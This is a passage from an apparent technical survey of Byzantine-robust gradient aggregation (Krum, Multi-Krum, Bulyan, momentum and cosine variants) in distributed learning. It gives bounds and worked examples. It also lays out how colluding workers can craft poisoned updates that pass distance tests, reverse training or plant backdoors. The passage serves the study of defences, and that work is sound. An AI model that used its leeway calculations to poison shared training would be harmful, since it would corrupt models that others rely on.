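The argument again starts from a selected false update B. At most n − f updates are selected and B is one of them, so at least one honest update missed out, and B's score is no higher than that update's. The honest update's score is at most (n − f) · D², because no two honest updates are farther apart than D. At least n − 2f of B's neighbours are honest, so the nearest of them lies within √((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · D of B. From there, any other honest update is at most D away. Every selected update is therefore within

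(1 + √((n − f)/(n − 2f))) · D

of every honest one. With 100 workers and f = 10, that is about 2.06 diameters.

Averaging then reduces the harm from false updates. When m = n − f, the selected group differs from the honest group by at most f swaps, each of which moves the average by at most 2.06 · D/(n − f). Ten swaps in a group of 90 give λ = 0.23. Krum does not average, so its λ stays at 2.06.

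This approach also avoids the restriction to a flat region. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that if each honest worker sends its momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, the expected squared gradient falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows, even if the noise does not vanish. In the example with 100 workers, their error bound for m = 90 is one-ninth of the bound for Krum. The proof still assumes that all honest workers draw on the same data distribution.

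In the abstract of their 2026 paper at ICLR, a machine learning conference, Bareilles and colleagues claim "the first proof that MultiKrum is a robust aggregation rule". Their rule is the same as Multi-Krum*, including the extra neighbour. They measure error against the variance of the honest updates instead of the diameter, but the 2022 result is easy to convert because the squared diameter of n − f updates is at most 2(n − f) times their variance. For n = 100, f = 10 and m = 90, the 2022 bound therefore limits the squared error to about 9.4 times the variance, which already makes the rule robust in the 2026 sense.

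Among these papers, the 2022 one gives the first sound proof for a one-pass Multi-Krum, so the 2026 paper's claim to priority does not hold as worded, and neither does the 2019 paper's claim to have settled the question. The 2026 paper adds direct bounds against the variance, which are usually much tighter when attackers are more than a few per cent of the workers, and limits on how good the rule can be.

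### One number for robustness

The variance-based measure comes from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. Take any n − f of the n updates as the honest ones. Let a be their average and v their variance, meaning their mean squared distance from a. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if

‖F − a‖² ≤ κ · v

for every possible set of updates and every choice of the n − f honest ones. The rule has to pass for every choice because the server does not know which updates are honest. Nothing in the definition is random, so it needs no assumption about how honest updates arise.

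Allouah and colleagues use κ to bound the training error when workers compute exact gradients on their own data. After T rounds, the squared gradient of the honest workers' average cost is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks like 1/T, where G² is an upper bound on how much the honest workers' gradients differ. If they all have the same data, G is zero and the error goes to zero as T grows. Otherwise, attackers may cause error that further training doesn't remove, and the limit on that error is proportional to κ.

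A κ of this kind does not rank rules reliably, because a rule that satisfies the inequality for κ = 2 also satisfies it for κ = 10. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define the robustness coefficient κ* as the smallest κ that works, or equivalently the worst case of the ratio:

κ* = sup ‖F − a‖² / v

The supremum runs over all sets of n updates and all choices of n − f honest ones, except when the honest updates are identical. A single bad set of updates is enough to give a lower bound on κ*, but proving an upper bound requires an argument that covers every set.

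No rule can achieve κ* = 0 when f is above zero. Suppose n − f updates are 0 and f are 1. If the zeros are the honest updates, they agree completely, so a robust rule must output 0. But the honest updates might instead be the f ones and n − 2f of the zeros. Their average is then f/(n − f), while the rule still outputs 0, so the ratio of its squared error to the honest updates' variance is f/(n − 2f). With 100 workers and f = 10, every rule has a κ* of at least 0.125.

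### The 2026 proof

Bareilles and colleagues define the score s(x) as the mean squared distance from x to its n − f nearest updates, including x itself. Their proof uses two lemmas.

The first result is that the m selected updates have an average score of at most 2v, provided m is no larger than n − f. The average of the m lowest scores cannot exceed the average score of the n − f honest updates. An honest update's score cannot exceed its mean squared distance to the honest group, because the score uses the nearest updates. The mean squared distance between two members of a group, averaged over all pairs, is twice the group's variance.

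The second lemma says that a low score puts an update near the honest average. The n − f nearest neighbours of x and the n − f honest updates are both drawn from the same n updates, so they have at least n − 2f members in common. These shared members are close to x because x has a low score, and close to a because the honest variance is v. Going from x to a through them gives

‖x − a‖² ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√s(x) + √v)²

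Putting 2v in place of the score gives the first upper bound, which covers every m from 1 to n − f:

κ* ≤ (√2 + 1)² · (n − f)/(n − 2f)

where (√2 + 1)² is about 5.83. The second upper bound takes advantage of averaging. At most f of the m selected updates are Byzantine, so the proof applies the lemmas only to those and treats the honest ones separately. For m ≥ f the result is

κ* ≤ (n − f)/(n − 2f) · (√((n − 2f)/m) + √(2f/m) + f/m)²

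which falls as m rises. Theorem 1 in the paper combines the two bounds but has its inequality sign the wrong way round. Theorems 5 and 6, on which it rests, have the sign right. With the neighbour count of 2017, the first bound still works if n − 2f − 2 replaces n − 2f.

For 100 workers and f = 10, the bounds are as follows.

| Updates averaged, m | κ* is at least | κ* is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Krum) | 1.20 | 6.56 |
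| 38 | 0.125 | 6.56 |
| 50 | 0.125 | 4.95 |
| 80 | 0.125 | 2.97 |
| 90 | 0.5 | 2.62 |
| 91 or more | infinite | infinite |

For m up to 38, the upper bound is no better than Krum's. The last row is infinite because an average of 91 updates must include at least one false update, which the attacker can place arbitrarily far away.

The new upper bound for Krum is 6.56, only slightly lower than the earlier bound of 6.75 from Allouah and colleagues. The new lower bound of 1.20 is a larger improvement over the universal bound of 0.125, the only one previously available.

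The ranges for Krum and for Multi-Krum with m = 90 overlap. The true values could be 1.3 for Krum and 2.5 for Multi-Krum, so the published bounds do not prove that Multi-Krum is more robust.

A small change to the proof separates Multi-Krum from Krum in this case. The deviations of the 90 honest updates from their average a add up to zero, so the deviations of the selected ones must cancel those of the omitted ones, and with m = 90 at most ten are omitted. Bareilles and colleagues don't use this fact and allow all the selected honest updates to deviate from a in the same direction. Using it limits the honest part of the error to 0.33 · √v. The same two lemmas limit the Byzantine part to 0.62 · √v, so κ* ≤ 0.95², or about 0.90, which is below Krum's minimum of 1.20. This calculation is not in the paper, and it stops separating the rules once f reaches 13.

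The coefficient κ* also improves on the 2017 condition. When honest updates are independent draws around g, the expected value of a is g and the expected value of v is just under dσ². The expected output is therefore within √κ* · √d · σ of g, so √κ* can replace η. For 25 workers and f = 5, the upper bounds on κ* give a factor of 2.8 for Krum and 2.1 for Multi-Krum with m = 20, while η is 11.3. Batches would have to grow about eightfold for Krum or fourfold for Multi-Krum, compared with 127-fold under the 2017 theorem. The factor for Krum depends only on the share of attackers, so with 20 among 100 workers it is still 2.8, while η is 36. This answers the question that Blanchard and colleagues left open about a smaller factor, at least for the version with the extra neighbour.

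### What the worst cases look like

The lower bounds come from simple arrangements of updates on a line. For Krum, suppose 49 honest workers send 1 and 41 send 0, so their average is 0.54. Ten Byzantine workers also send 0, which makes 0 the majority with 51 updates. Krum selects a single update, in this case 0, and its squared error is 1.20 times the variance of the honest updates. Multi-Krum with m = 90 has a squared error of only 0.05 times the variance, because it averages all 51 zeros with 39 of the ones and outputs 0.43.

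A different arrangement is bad for Multi-Krum. It has three clusters:

- 10 honest updates at −1
- 80 honest updates at 0
- 10 Byzantine updates just below +1, for example at 0.999

An update at 0 has 79 others at the same value and scores about 10/90, or 0.11. An honest update at −1 has nine others at the same value, and the rest of its neighbourhood is the 80 zeros at distance 1, so it scores 80/90, or 0.89. The Byzantine updates are grouped in the same way on the positive side of 0, but they are slightly less than 1 from the zeros, so they score slightly lower than the honest updates at −1.

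With m = 90, Multi-Krum selects the 80 zeros and then the ten Byzantine updates, leaving out all ten honest updates at −1. The honest average is −0.11 and the output is +0.11, so the squared error is 0.049. Dividing this by the honest variance of 0.099 gives the ratio of 0.5 in the table. With m = 80, Multi-Krum would select only the zeros, so the output would be 0 and the ratio would be 0.125, the lowest worst-case ratio that any rule can achieve.

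In this round the model moves in exactly the wrong direction, even though κ* is only 0.5. The honest average is small compared with the spread of the honest updates, so an error well within the bound can reverse it. None of the attackers' updates is extreme, and each is slightly closer to the centre than the honest updates it displaces.

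## Why distance is a weak test in models with many parameters

The bounds on Multi-Krum limit its error to a multiple of the spread among honest updates. In a model with many parameters, that spread can be much larger than the gradient the server is trying to estimate. A false update can then lie far from the true gradient and still score better than every honest one.

### Why a false update can look more central than an honest one

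If the noise in each of the d parameters has standard deviation σ, the expected squared distance between an honest update and the true gradient g is dσ². The expected squared distance between two honest updates is 2dσ², because their noise is independent and the variances add.

Suppose an attacker sends g + δ, where δ is a displacement of its choosing. This update carries no sampling noise, so its expected squared distance from an honest update is

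dσ² + ‖δ‖²

That is less than 2dσ² as long as

‖δ‖ < √d · σ

This limit is the attacker's leeway. A false update within it is closer to the honest updates than they are to each other, so it gets the lowest score. With a million parameters and σ = 0.001, the leeway is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. If the gradient has length 0.1, the leeway is ten times that, and the attacker can send a vector almost nine times as long as the gradient, pointing the opposite way.

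With few parameters, random variation would make this limit less sharp. In the earlier example with two parameters, some honest updates scored more than twice as high as others. With a million parameters and independent noise, the squared distance between two honest updates typically varies by only about 0.14% around 2dσ². All the honest updates then lie at nearly the same distance from the true gradient g, and none is close to it. If a worker could send g, it would score about half as much as any honest update.

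Colluders have more leeway. When f workers send the same false update, each has f − 1 neighbours at distance zero and needs only n − 2f − 1 honest ones to complete its score. Once the false updates are more than √d · σ away from g, an honest update's neighbours are all honest. The false updates score lower as long as

(n − 2f − 1) · (dσ² + ‖δ‖²) < (n − f − 2) · 2dσ²

which simplifies to

‖δ‖ < √((n − 3)/(n − 2f − 1)) · √d · σ

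With 25 workers and f = 5, Multi-Krum scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its 18 nearest neighbours. If the five malicious workers all send the same false update, each copy has four neighbours at distance zero and 14 honest ones, while an honest update has 18 honest neighbours. The false update can therefore be about 1.25 · √d · σ from the honest mean and still score as well as a typical honest update, where d is the number of parameters and σ is the standard deviation of honest updates in each parameter. The factor 1.25 is √(22/14).

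This formula is a calculation for independent noise in high dimension, not a published theorem. Real noise is correlated between parameters, and some workers' updates are noisier than others, so the limit is less sharp in practice. For the largest f that Krum allows, the formula agrees with an estimate in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2018) that the leeway grows with √d and with a root of f. At that f, where n = 2f + 3, the formula gives exactly √f · √d · σ.

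The next table shows how far such updates can move the output, in multiples of √d · σ. Multi-Krum averages m = n − f updates, including all the false ones. The last column shows how far the same false updates would move a plain average.

| Workers | Byzantine | Krum | Multi-Krum | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| 25 | 11 | 3.32 | 2.61 | 1.46 |
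| 100 | 20 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 48 | 5.69 | 5.25 | 2.73 |

Multi-Krum does much better than Krum when attackers are few, because it dilutes the false updates with honest ones. But it does worse than plain averaging, because it discards honest updates and keeps all the false ones. The difference is small when attackers are few, but when nearly half of the workers are Byzantine, the false updates shift Multi-Krum's output almost twice as far. (Averaging has no limit on how far a false update can lie, so it is still the worse choice overall.)

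Reducing m increases the share of false updates in the output here, because they score better than honest ones. With 25 workers and f = 5, an operator who sets m = 5 gets an output made up entirely of false updates. A low m protects against false updates that instead score worse than honest ones.

An attacker that cannot see the honest updates has to estimate g, and the error in its estimate reduces the leeway. If five colluders pool gradients as noisy as the honest ones, the squared error of their estimate is dσ²/5, and the leeway falls from 1.25 to 1.17. A lone attacker with one ordinary gradient has no leeway, because its estimate is as noisy as an honest update.

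### How this fits with the convergence theorem

The 2017 theorem guarantees that Krum's expected output points roughly along the gradient, but only if the gradient is longer than η · √d · σ. With 25 workers and f = 5, η is 11.3. In the example, √d · σ is 1, so the gradient would have to be longer than 11.3. Its actual length is 0.1, so the theorem doesn't apply and can't rule out a reversed update.

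The theorem assumes that sampling noise is small compared with the gradient. If that were true, the same leeway would do little harm, because a displacement of 1.25 turns a gradient of length 11.3 by at most about 6 degrees. The theorem is correct, but it covers only training that meets this assumption.

The newer bounds have the same limitation. The robustness coefficient κ* that Bareilles and colleagues define does not depend on the number of parameters, d, but it multiplies the variance of the honest updates, which is about dσ². A rule with a small κ* can therefore still produce an output dominated by error when d is large.

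Whether the premise holds in practice depends on the model, the batch size and the stage of training. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) estimates the ratio of noise to gradient over the first 100 steps of training for several batch sizes and compares it with the ratio that Multi-Krum requires. According to the paper, rules are open to attack when the ratio is too high, and a larger f makes the requirement stricter. Measuring only the first 100 steps probably favours Multi-Krum, because the gradients have not yet shrunk.

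Larger batches reduce the noise only slowly. Every honest worker would need batches about 157 times as large to bring the leeway in the example down from 1.25 to the length of the gradient.

### A large error in one parameter

Euclidean distance adds up the squared differences over all parameters, so a small disagreement on every parameter can produce the same distance as a huge disagreement on one. El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) exploited this by putting the whole displacement into a single parameter. In the example, that parameter can be off by 1, which is 1,000 times its normal noise, while all the others look normal.

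They do not dispute the proof that Krum converges, but they aimed to show that convergence is not enough. An extreme value in one parameter can push the model into a flat region where it is useless and the gradient is too small to move it out.

They tested Krum and a related rule, GeoMed, which selects the update with the smallest total distance to all the others. For MNIST, they trained a small network of about 80,000 parameters with 30 honest workers and 27 Byzantine ones, the most that Krum allows. The attack lasted only the first 50 rounds, but the models trained with Krum and GeoMed had still not recovered 950 rounds later.

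The CIFAR-10 experiment used a network of about a million parameters, with 21 honest workers and 18 Byzantine ones, and the attack continued throughout. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33%, and GeoMed had not produced a useful model. Brute, an exhaustive search for the tightest group of n − f updates, resisted the attack on both datasets. However, Brute was feasible only with 11 workers and used larger batches, so the comparison favours it.

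Nearly half of the workers in these tests were Byzantine. El Mhamdi and colleagues also ran a test with nine Byzantine workers out of 39. On MNIST, Krum still failed with an initial learning rate of 1. With a rate of 0.2, it withstood the attack, but the model learned much more slowly. The learning rate matters because the server multiplies the false value by this rate before applying it to the model.

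The experiments did not include Multi-Krum. With 27 attackers among 57 workers and m = 30, it would have offered little protection, since 27 of the 30 selected updates could be false. With nine attackers among 39 workers and the same m, false updates would make up 30% of the average, which would still leave the attacked parameter off by more than 100 times its normal noise on MNIST.

### Bulyan

The 2018 paper also proposed a defence, Bulyan, named after a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire. It has two stages:

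1. The server runs Krum repeatedly, setting aside the selected update each time, until it has n − 2f updates.
2. For each parameter separately, it takes the median of those updates and averages the n − 4f values closest to it.

The second stage removes an extreme value in a single parameter, even if the update that contains it has passed the distance test. This works only if honest values form a majority among the selected updates, so Bulyan requires n ≥ 4f + 3. With 100 workers, Bulyan tolerates 24 attackers, compared with 48 for Krum. Its computation time is still of order n²d, as for Krum.

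By the last pass of the first stage, only 2f + 1 updates are left, two fewer than Krum requires. A later version by El-Mhamdi and colleagues corrects this by stopping after n − 2f − 2 selections.

The 2018 paper proves that each parameter of Bulyan's output differs from any honest worker's value by an amount of order σ on average, where σ is the noise in one parameter. The paper writes this as σ/√d because its σ measures the noise of the whole vector. Krum allows a difference of order √d · σ in one parameter, so Bulyan reduces the possible difference by a factor of √d. The last step of the proof divides a bound on the whole vector by √d, which is valid only if the noise is spread about evenly over the parameters. The proof also treats honest workers selected for their position on either side of a value as if they were chosen at random, so the constant in the bound should depend on n.

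In the test with nine attackers among 39 workers, Bulyan was as accurate as averaging only the honest updates, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Without an attack, it converged about as fast as averaging when batches had at least 24 images for MNIST and 36 for CIFAR-10.

The overview *Adversary-resilient Distributed and Decentralized Statistical Inference and Machine Learning* (2019) reports a separate comparison that also found Bulyan among the most stable rules under attack and Krum among the most affected. Krum also lost more accuracy than Bulyan when there was no attack.

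Multi-Bulyan is a faster version of Bulyan. Each pass of its first stage produces both Krum's single winner and Multi-Krum's average. The server computes the medians from the winners but takes the values for the final output from the averages, which are less noisy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues claim that Multi-Bulyan keeps Bulyan's limit on each parameter and runs at roughly (n − 2f)/n of the speed of averaging. Its convergence guarantee relies on the argument about averaging within a convex cone, which has the gap described earlier.

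The 2018 paper also suggests that plain Multi-Krum may be enough against attackers with modest resources. It argues that an attacker would have to collect every honest update and solve a regression problem to find the most harmful vector that the rule would accept. With 100 workers and a billion parameters, that would take about 10²⁰ operations per round. But this figure assumes that the attacker needs the answer to within one part in a billion. A rough estimate of how far an update can deviate and still be accepted is enough to do damage, and the paper notes that an attacker may not need to see the honest updates at all.

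### A small error in every parameter

Bulyan's bound allows an error of about σ in each parameter. Over d parameters, these errors add up to a displacement of √d · σ, the same leeway as before. In the example, a displacement of 1 spread over a million parameters is 0.001 each, or one standard deviation. Checking parameters one at a time doesn't reveal this displacement, because about a third of honest values are at least that far from their mean.

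Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) tested displacements of this kind in *A Little Is Enough*, using 51 workers and the same two network designs as the 2018 paper. Without an attack, the models reached 96.1% accuracy on MNIST and 59.6% on CIFAR-10.

They first measured how much accuracy falls when every worker's parameters are shifted and the server simply averages them. A shift of one standard deviation reduced accuracy to 82.4% on MNIST and 20.9% on CIFAR-10. They attribute the greater harm on CIFAR-10, the harder task, to greater disagreement among honest workers.

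They then shifted only the attackers' updates. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the workers corrupt and a shift of one standard deviation. The reported drops must be relative to the original 59.6%, which could not fall by 66 percentage points.

| Rule | Reported drop | Accuracy this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
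| Krum | 66% | 20% |

Krum's result is almost the same as when all workers send shifted updates, as one would expect if it selects a false update in nearly every round. Even with only 5% of workers corrupt, its accuracy fell by 33%.

Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the false updates with all the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues point out that averaging is not a realistic choice, because a cruder attack easily defeats it.

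Bulyan did badly because its first stage discards honest updates and keeps the false ones. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, it keeps 27 updates, of which 12 can be false, so the false share can rise from 24% to 44%. The second stage then takes the median of each parameter. If the noise is normally distributed and the shift is one standard deviation, the median equals the false value for about 70% of the parameters. For those parameters, Bulyan then averages the three values closest to the median, all of which are false.

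Baruch and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum either, but the same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of the damage. With ten attackers among 51 workers and m = 41, a shift of one standard deviation moves Multi-Krum's output by 0.24σ per parameter, compared with 0.20σ for plain averaging and the full σ for Krum. The damage should therefore be much closer to the 28% for averaging than to the 66% for Krum.

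The leeway formula is only a guide to such experiments. On MNIST, Baruch and colleagues used 12 attackers and a shift of 1.5 standard deviations. Krum still selected the false updates, even though the shift exceeded the formula's limit of about 1.36.

In these attacks, the colluders estimated the mean and the noise from their own data, without seeing any honest update. They also used small displacements to plant backdoors, with little or no loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

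### Momentum computed by the workers

A small error can do a lot of damage if it points the same way in every round. In the example with 25 workers, f = 5 and m = 20, the false updates shift Multi-Krum's output by 0.31 per round. Over 100 rounds with a steady gradient, the gradient contributes a total of 10 and the false updates contribute 31. The noise from the honest updates mostly cancels out and contributes only about 2. (The learning rate scales all three equally.)

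Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that limiting the attackers' influence in each round is not enough, because they can coordinate their errors across rounds until training diverges. One of their remedies is to have each worker send its momentum instead of its latest gradient:

momentum(new) = β · momentum(old) + (1 − β) · gradient

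The average covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds, where the coefficient β lies between 0 and 1. If the gradient changes slowly, averaging leaves it almost intact but reduces the noise by a factor of √((1 + β)/(1 − β)). The honest updates therefore move closer together, which leaves less leeway for a poisoned update. The table continues the example with a gradient of length 0.1.

| β | Noise shrinks by a factor of | Leeway | Shift in Multi-Krum's output |
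|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 4.4 | 0.29 | 0.07 |
| 0.99 | 14 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 0.999 | 45 | 0.03 | 0.007 |

With β = 0.99, even Krum's leeway is slightly shorter than the gradient. A false update displaced by 1.25, which would have passed before, is now about 18 times as far from g as an honest one. Attackers can still displace their updates by smaller amounts in every round, but no longer by enough to outweigh the gradient.

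For this to work, the workers have to compute the momentum themselves. If the server computes it, it does so after Multi-Krum has selected the updates, when a false update has already passed the distance test. With plain averaging, the result is the same whether the workers or the server compute the momentum, because the order of the two averages doesn't matter.

*Distributed Momentum for Byzantine-resilient Stochastic Gradient Descent* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault, 2021) supports this with tests of two attacks and six defences in 736 configurations, each run five times. Where an attack had reduced the best accuracy by at least 20%, worker momentum always improved it, and in more than 60% of those cases it recovered at least 20%.

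El Mhamdi and colleagues describe their method as increasing the variance while reducing its ratio to the gradient. If a worker adds up its past gradients, the noise grows, but the gradient grows much faster. Averaging them reduces the noise instead, but improves the ratio by the same factor. This ratio determines whether the leeway that a distance test gives an attacker is dangerous.

Farhadkhani and colleagues tested a version of Krum with one extra neighbour, along with five other rules that meet their definition of resilience. They used five attackers among 15 workers on MNIST and five among 25 on CIFAR-10. Without momentum, small displacements like those Baruch and colleagues used could seriously harm training. With momentum (β = 0.99), all six rules reached about the same accuracy as training without an attack.

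One aggregation rule that does not meet their definition did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without momentum. Centred clipping, which Karimireddy and colleagues propose, resisted small displacements with β = 0.99 but did much worse against workers with false labels. Its guarantee also requires prior knowledge of the noise and fewer than about 10% Byzantine workers.

The running average includes gradients from earlier rounds, when the model had different parameters, so it lags behind the true gradient. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that raising β brings the honest workers' running averages closer together but moves their mean further from the true gradient. They balance the two effects in their proof by moving β closer to 1 as the learning rate falls.

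Momentum also requires workers to take part regularly. If a server samples a few thousand phones from millions, most of the sampled phones have no recent gradients to average. The defence therefore suits a data centre or a small group of institutions better than a large population of phones.

*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) proposes two methods that further reduce the variance of honest messages, and tests them with eight attackers among 20 workers. Both converged quickly and outperformed the other training algorithms under attacks that included small displacements. The earlier algorithm Byz-VR-MARINA also converged quickly but fluctuated heavily under attack.

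### Scoring by layer or by angle

Another approach keeps the selection procedure but changes the distance. In *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via Layerwise aggregation and cosine distance*, García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues (2025) note that a network's layers differ greatly in size. In one of their models, the first convolutional layer has about 600 parameters and the first dense layer has 1.6 million, so a distance over the whole model depends almost entirely on the dense layer.

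The first change is to run the aggregation rule separately on each layer, so that the server can select different workers for different layers. The second is to replace Euclidean distance with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two updates. Since cosine distance ignores length, the method also shortens any update longer than the median length.

Scoring by layer limits large errors in a single parameter. A false value in the small convolutional layer has to pass a distance test over 600 parameters instead of more than 1.6 million. This reduces the largest error a lone attacker can introduce there from about 1,300 standard deviations to about 25. Scoring by layer does not help against a small error in every parameter, because each layer then contains its share of both the displacement and the noise.

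García-Márquez and colleagues claim that scoring by layer also improves the 2017 guarantee, because the angle in that theorem grows with √d and each layer has fewer parameters. But each layer also has only part of the gradient. If the million parameters in the example form 100 equal layers that share the gradient equally, the noise in each layer falls from 1 to 0.1 and the gradient from 0.1 to 0.01, so the ratio of noise to gradient is still ten. If the ratio differs between layers, the worst layer has a higher ratio than the whole model, and that layer determines the guarantee. Scoring by layer therefore either leaves the theoretical bound unchanged or weakens it.

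Their experiments include Multi-Krum under the name Bulyan. The rule averages the five updates with the lowest Krum scores and has no second stage. The table shows its average accuracy over the last ten rounds of training. Under attack, the Byzantine workers trained on random labels.

| Dataset | Multi-Krum, no attack | Multi-Krum, attack | By layer, attack | Cosine, attack | Both, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
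| CIFAR-10 | 82.8% | 82.6% | 82.7% | 94.6% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.2% | 88.2% | 88.3% | 90.1% | 89.9% |
| EMNIST (digits, one writer per worker) | 93.0% | 92.9% | 93.2% | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| CelebA (smiling or not, one person per worker) | 81.0% | 82.9% | 75.7% | 90.4% | 89.9% |

Cosine distance with clipping raises accuracy on all four datasets, by 12 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Scoring by layer adds almost nothing and lowers accuracy on CelebA.

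These gains come mainly from correcting a weakness in normal training, though, rather than from resisting the attack. Cosine distance improved accuracy by similar amounts when there was no attack, and the attack barely affected ordinary Multi-Krum, whose accuracy on CelebA was slightly higher under attack than without it. Part of the weakness may come from averaging only five updates when most of the datasets were divided among 200 workers, so a larger m might close some of the gap.

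The source of the improvement is also unclear. If all updates had the same length, squared Euclidean distance would be proportional to cosine distance and both would select the same workers, so the improvement must come from differences in length or from the clipping. One possible explanation is that Euclidean scoring favours short updates, which tend to be closer to all the others but change the model less.

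García-Márquez and colleagues did not test either of the displacements that exploit the leeway, but the running example suggests how cosine distance would treat them. Noise makes up most of each honest update's length, so honest updates are nearly at right angles to each other, with a cosine distance of about 0.99. An update that points exactly against the gradient has a cosine distance of about 1.10 from each of them. A lone attacker who sends it gets a worse score than the honest workers, whereas Euclidean distance would favour the same update at up to almost nine times the gradient's length.

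Colluding workers can still get a reversed update selected. With 25 workers and f = 5, five identical reversed updates each have four neighbours at distance zero and 14 at 1.10, for a score of 15.4. An honest update has 18 neighbours at 0.99 and scores 17.8. The server selects all five false updates because their scores are lower, and the clipping allows each to be about ten times as long as the gradient.

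## Attacks that pass the distance test

An update can lie near honest ones and still point in the wrong direction or plant a backdoor. Multi-Krum relies on the argument that honest updates lie close together, so any update the server selects lies near them and can do little harm. The robustness proofs limit how far a selected false update can be from the honest group, but they don't show that an update within that limit is harmless.

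### Distance does not fix direction

A small training step lowers the cost only if the server's output points within 90° of the true gradient g. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Fall of Empires*, make this the test of an aggregation rule. Under their definition, a rule F tolerates Byzantine workers if

⟨g, E F⟩ ≥ 0

Limiting the aggregate's distance from the true gradient guarantees a positive inner product between the two only while that limit is smaller than the gradient's length. Xie and colleagues do not dispute the earlier proofs. The 2017 definition of resilience is stricter than theirs, but Krum is guaranteed to meet it only while the gradient is large compared with the noise.

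Their attack, inner-product manipulation, exploits cases that guarantee doesn't cover. Every Byzantine worker sends the average of the honest updates multiplied by −ε, so the false updates point in the opposite direction and ε sets their length. Such updates can easily fit within the leeway. In the earlier example with a million parameters, Krum favours a reversed vector up to almost nine times as long as the gradient.

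Xie and colleagues also give an example with one parameter and nine workers. Six workers are honest, and their updates average 0.22. The other three all send −0.1. Each update is scored by its distances to its four nearest neighbours.

| Update | Krum score |
|---|---|
| −0.1 (each of the three false updates) | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0.030 |
| 0.02 | 0.044 |
| 0.14 | 0.106 |
| 0.26 | 0.144 |
| 0.38 | 0.216 |
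| 0.50 | 0.432 |

Krum outputs −0.1, and the model moves backwards. The false updates are hardly outliers, since −0.1 is closer than 0.14 to the honest update at 0.

In their experiment, 11 of 25 workers were Byzantine, the most that Krum allows, and the task was CIFAR-10. Krum failed when the reversed vectors were short and even when they were as long as the honest average (ε = 1), but it withstood vectors ten times that length (ε = 10). The coordinate-wise median, by contrast, failed against long reversed vectors. The 2017 experiments with Krum looked reassuring because Blanchard and colleagues scaled their reversed gradient to a large length, and Krum rejects long vectors.

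Xie and colleagues prove that the attack works under certain conditions, including more than 20 honest workers for ε = 1 and more than 884 for ε = 0.1. Their experiment had only 14, well outside these conditions, but Krum still failed, as they had anticipated.

### What averaging changes

When Krum selects a reversed update, that update is the whole output. Multi-Krum averages it with honest ones. Take 25 workers, f = 5 and m = 20, and suppose the server selects all five false updates, each displaced from g by δ. If the 15 honest updates it selects average out to about g, the output is

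F ≈ (15g + 5(g + δ)) / 20 = g + δ/4

The output moves by only a quarter of the displacement, so reversing the step requires a displacement more than four times as long as the gradient. To achieve this, the attacker must send a vector that points opposite to the gradient and is more than three times as long. These figures are calculated from the rule's definition, and Xie and colleagues did not test Multi-Krum.

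The same calculation gives the displacement that reverses the step for other numbers of attackers, in multiples of the gradient's length.

| Byzantine workers among 25 | Krum | Multi-Krum, m = n − f | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 1 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| 11 | 1 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Whether a displacement this large passes the distance test depends on the noise. With the leeway calculated earlier, five colluders among 25 workers can reverse Krum's update once the gradient is shorter than 1.25 times a worker's typical error. To reverse Multi-Krum's update, they need the gradient to be shorter than 0.31 times that error. Averaging therefore delays the danger until later in training.

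With 11 attackers, averaging helps much less. In the experiment by Xie and colleagues, Multi-Krum with m = 14 would have averaged 11 false updates with three honest ones. At ε = 0.1 the output would still have pointed in the gradient's direction, with about a seventh of its length, but at ε = 0.5 it would have pointed in the opposite direction.

The honest updates that Multi-Krum selects may also be a biased sample. In the one-parameter example with m = 6, it selects the three false updates and the honest values nearest to them, 0, 0.02 and 0.14. Its output is −0.02, so the model still moves backwards, though much less than with Krum. The plain average of all nine updates is +0.11.

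### Attacks fitted to Krum

In *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019) treat the attack as an optimisation problem. They determine whether each parameter would rise or fall in an honest round, then push the model as far as possible the other way with a false update that Krum will still select. A simpler attack, such as sending a reversed gradient of fixed length, doesn't take the details of Krum's selection rule into account.

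The 20 attackers among 100 workers send near-copies of one update, which gives them the extra leeway of colluders. The spread of the honest updates makes the attack possible, but it also limits the displacement. Fang and colleagues prove an upper limit that grows with this spread. For independent noise, the limit is about 2.6σ per parameter, roughly twice the 1.28σ that the leeway formula gives.

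The attacker has one of two levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, it sees every worker's data and model. With partial knowledge, it sees only those of the 20 workers it controls, and estimates the rest from what those workers would have sent if they were honest. In both cases it knows the aggregation rule. The table shows the resulting error rates with Krum. Under "swapped labels", the attacker only corrupts the training data of the workers it controls.

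| Dataset | No attack | Swapped labels | Partial knowledge | Full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 11% | 10% | 75% | 77% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 16% | 16% | 90% | 91% |
| CH-MNIST (tissue images) | 29% | 43% | 73% | 81% |
| Breast Cancer Wisconsin | 3% | 14% | 17% | 17% |

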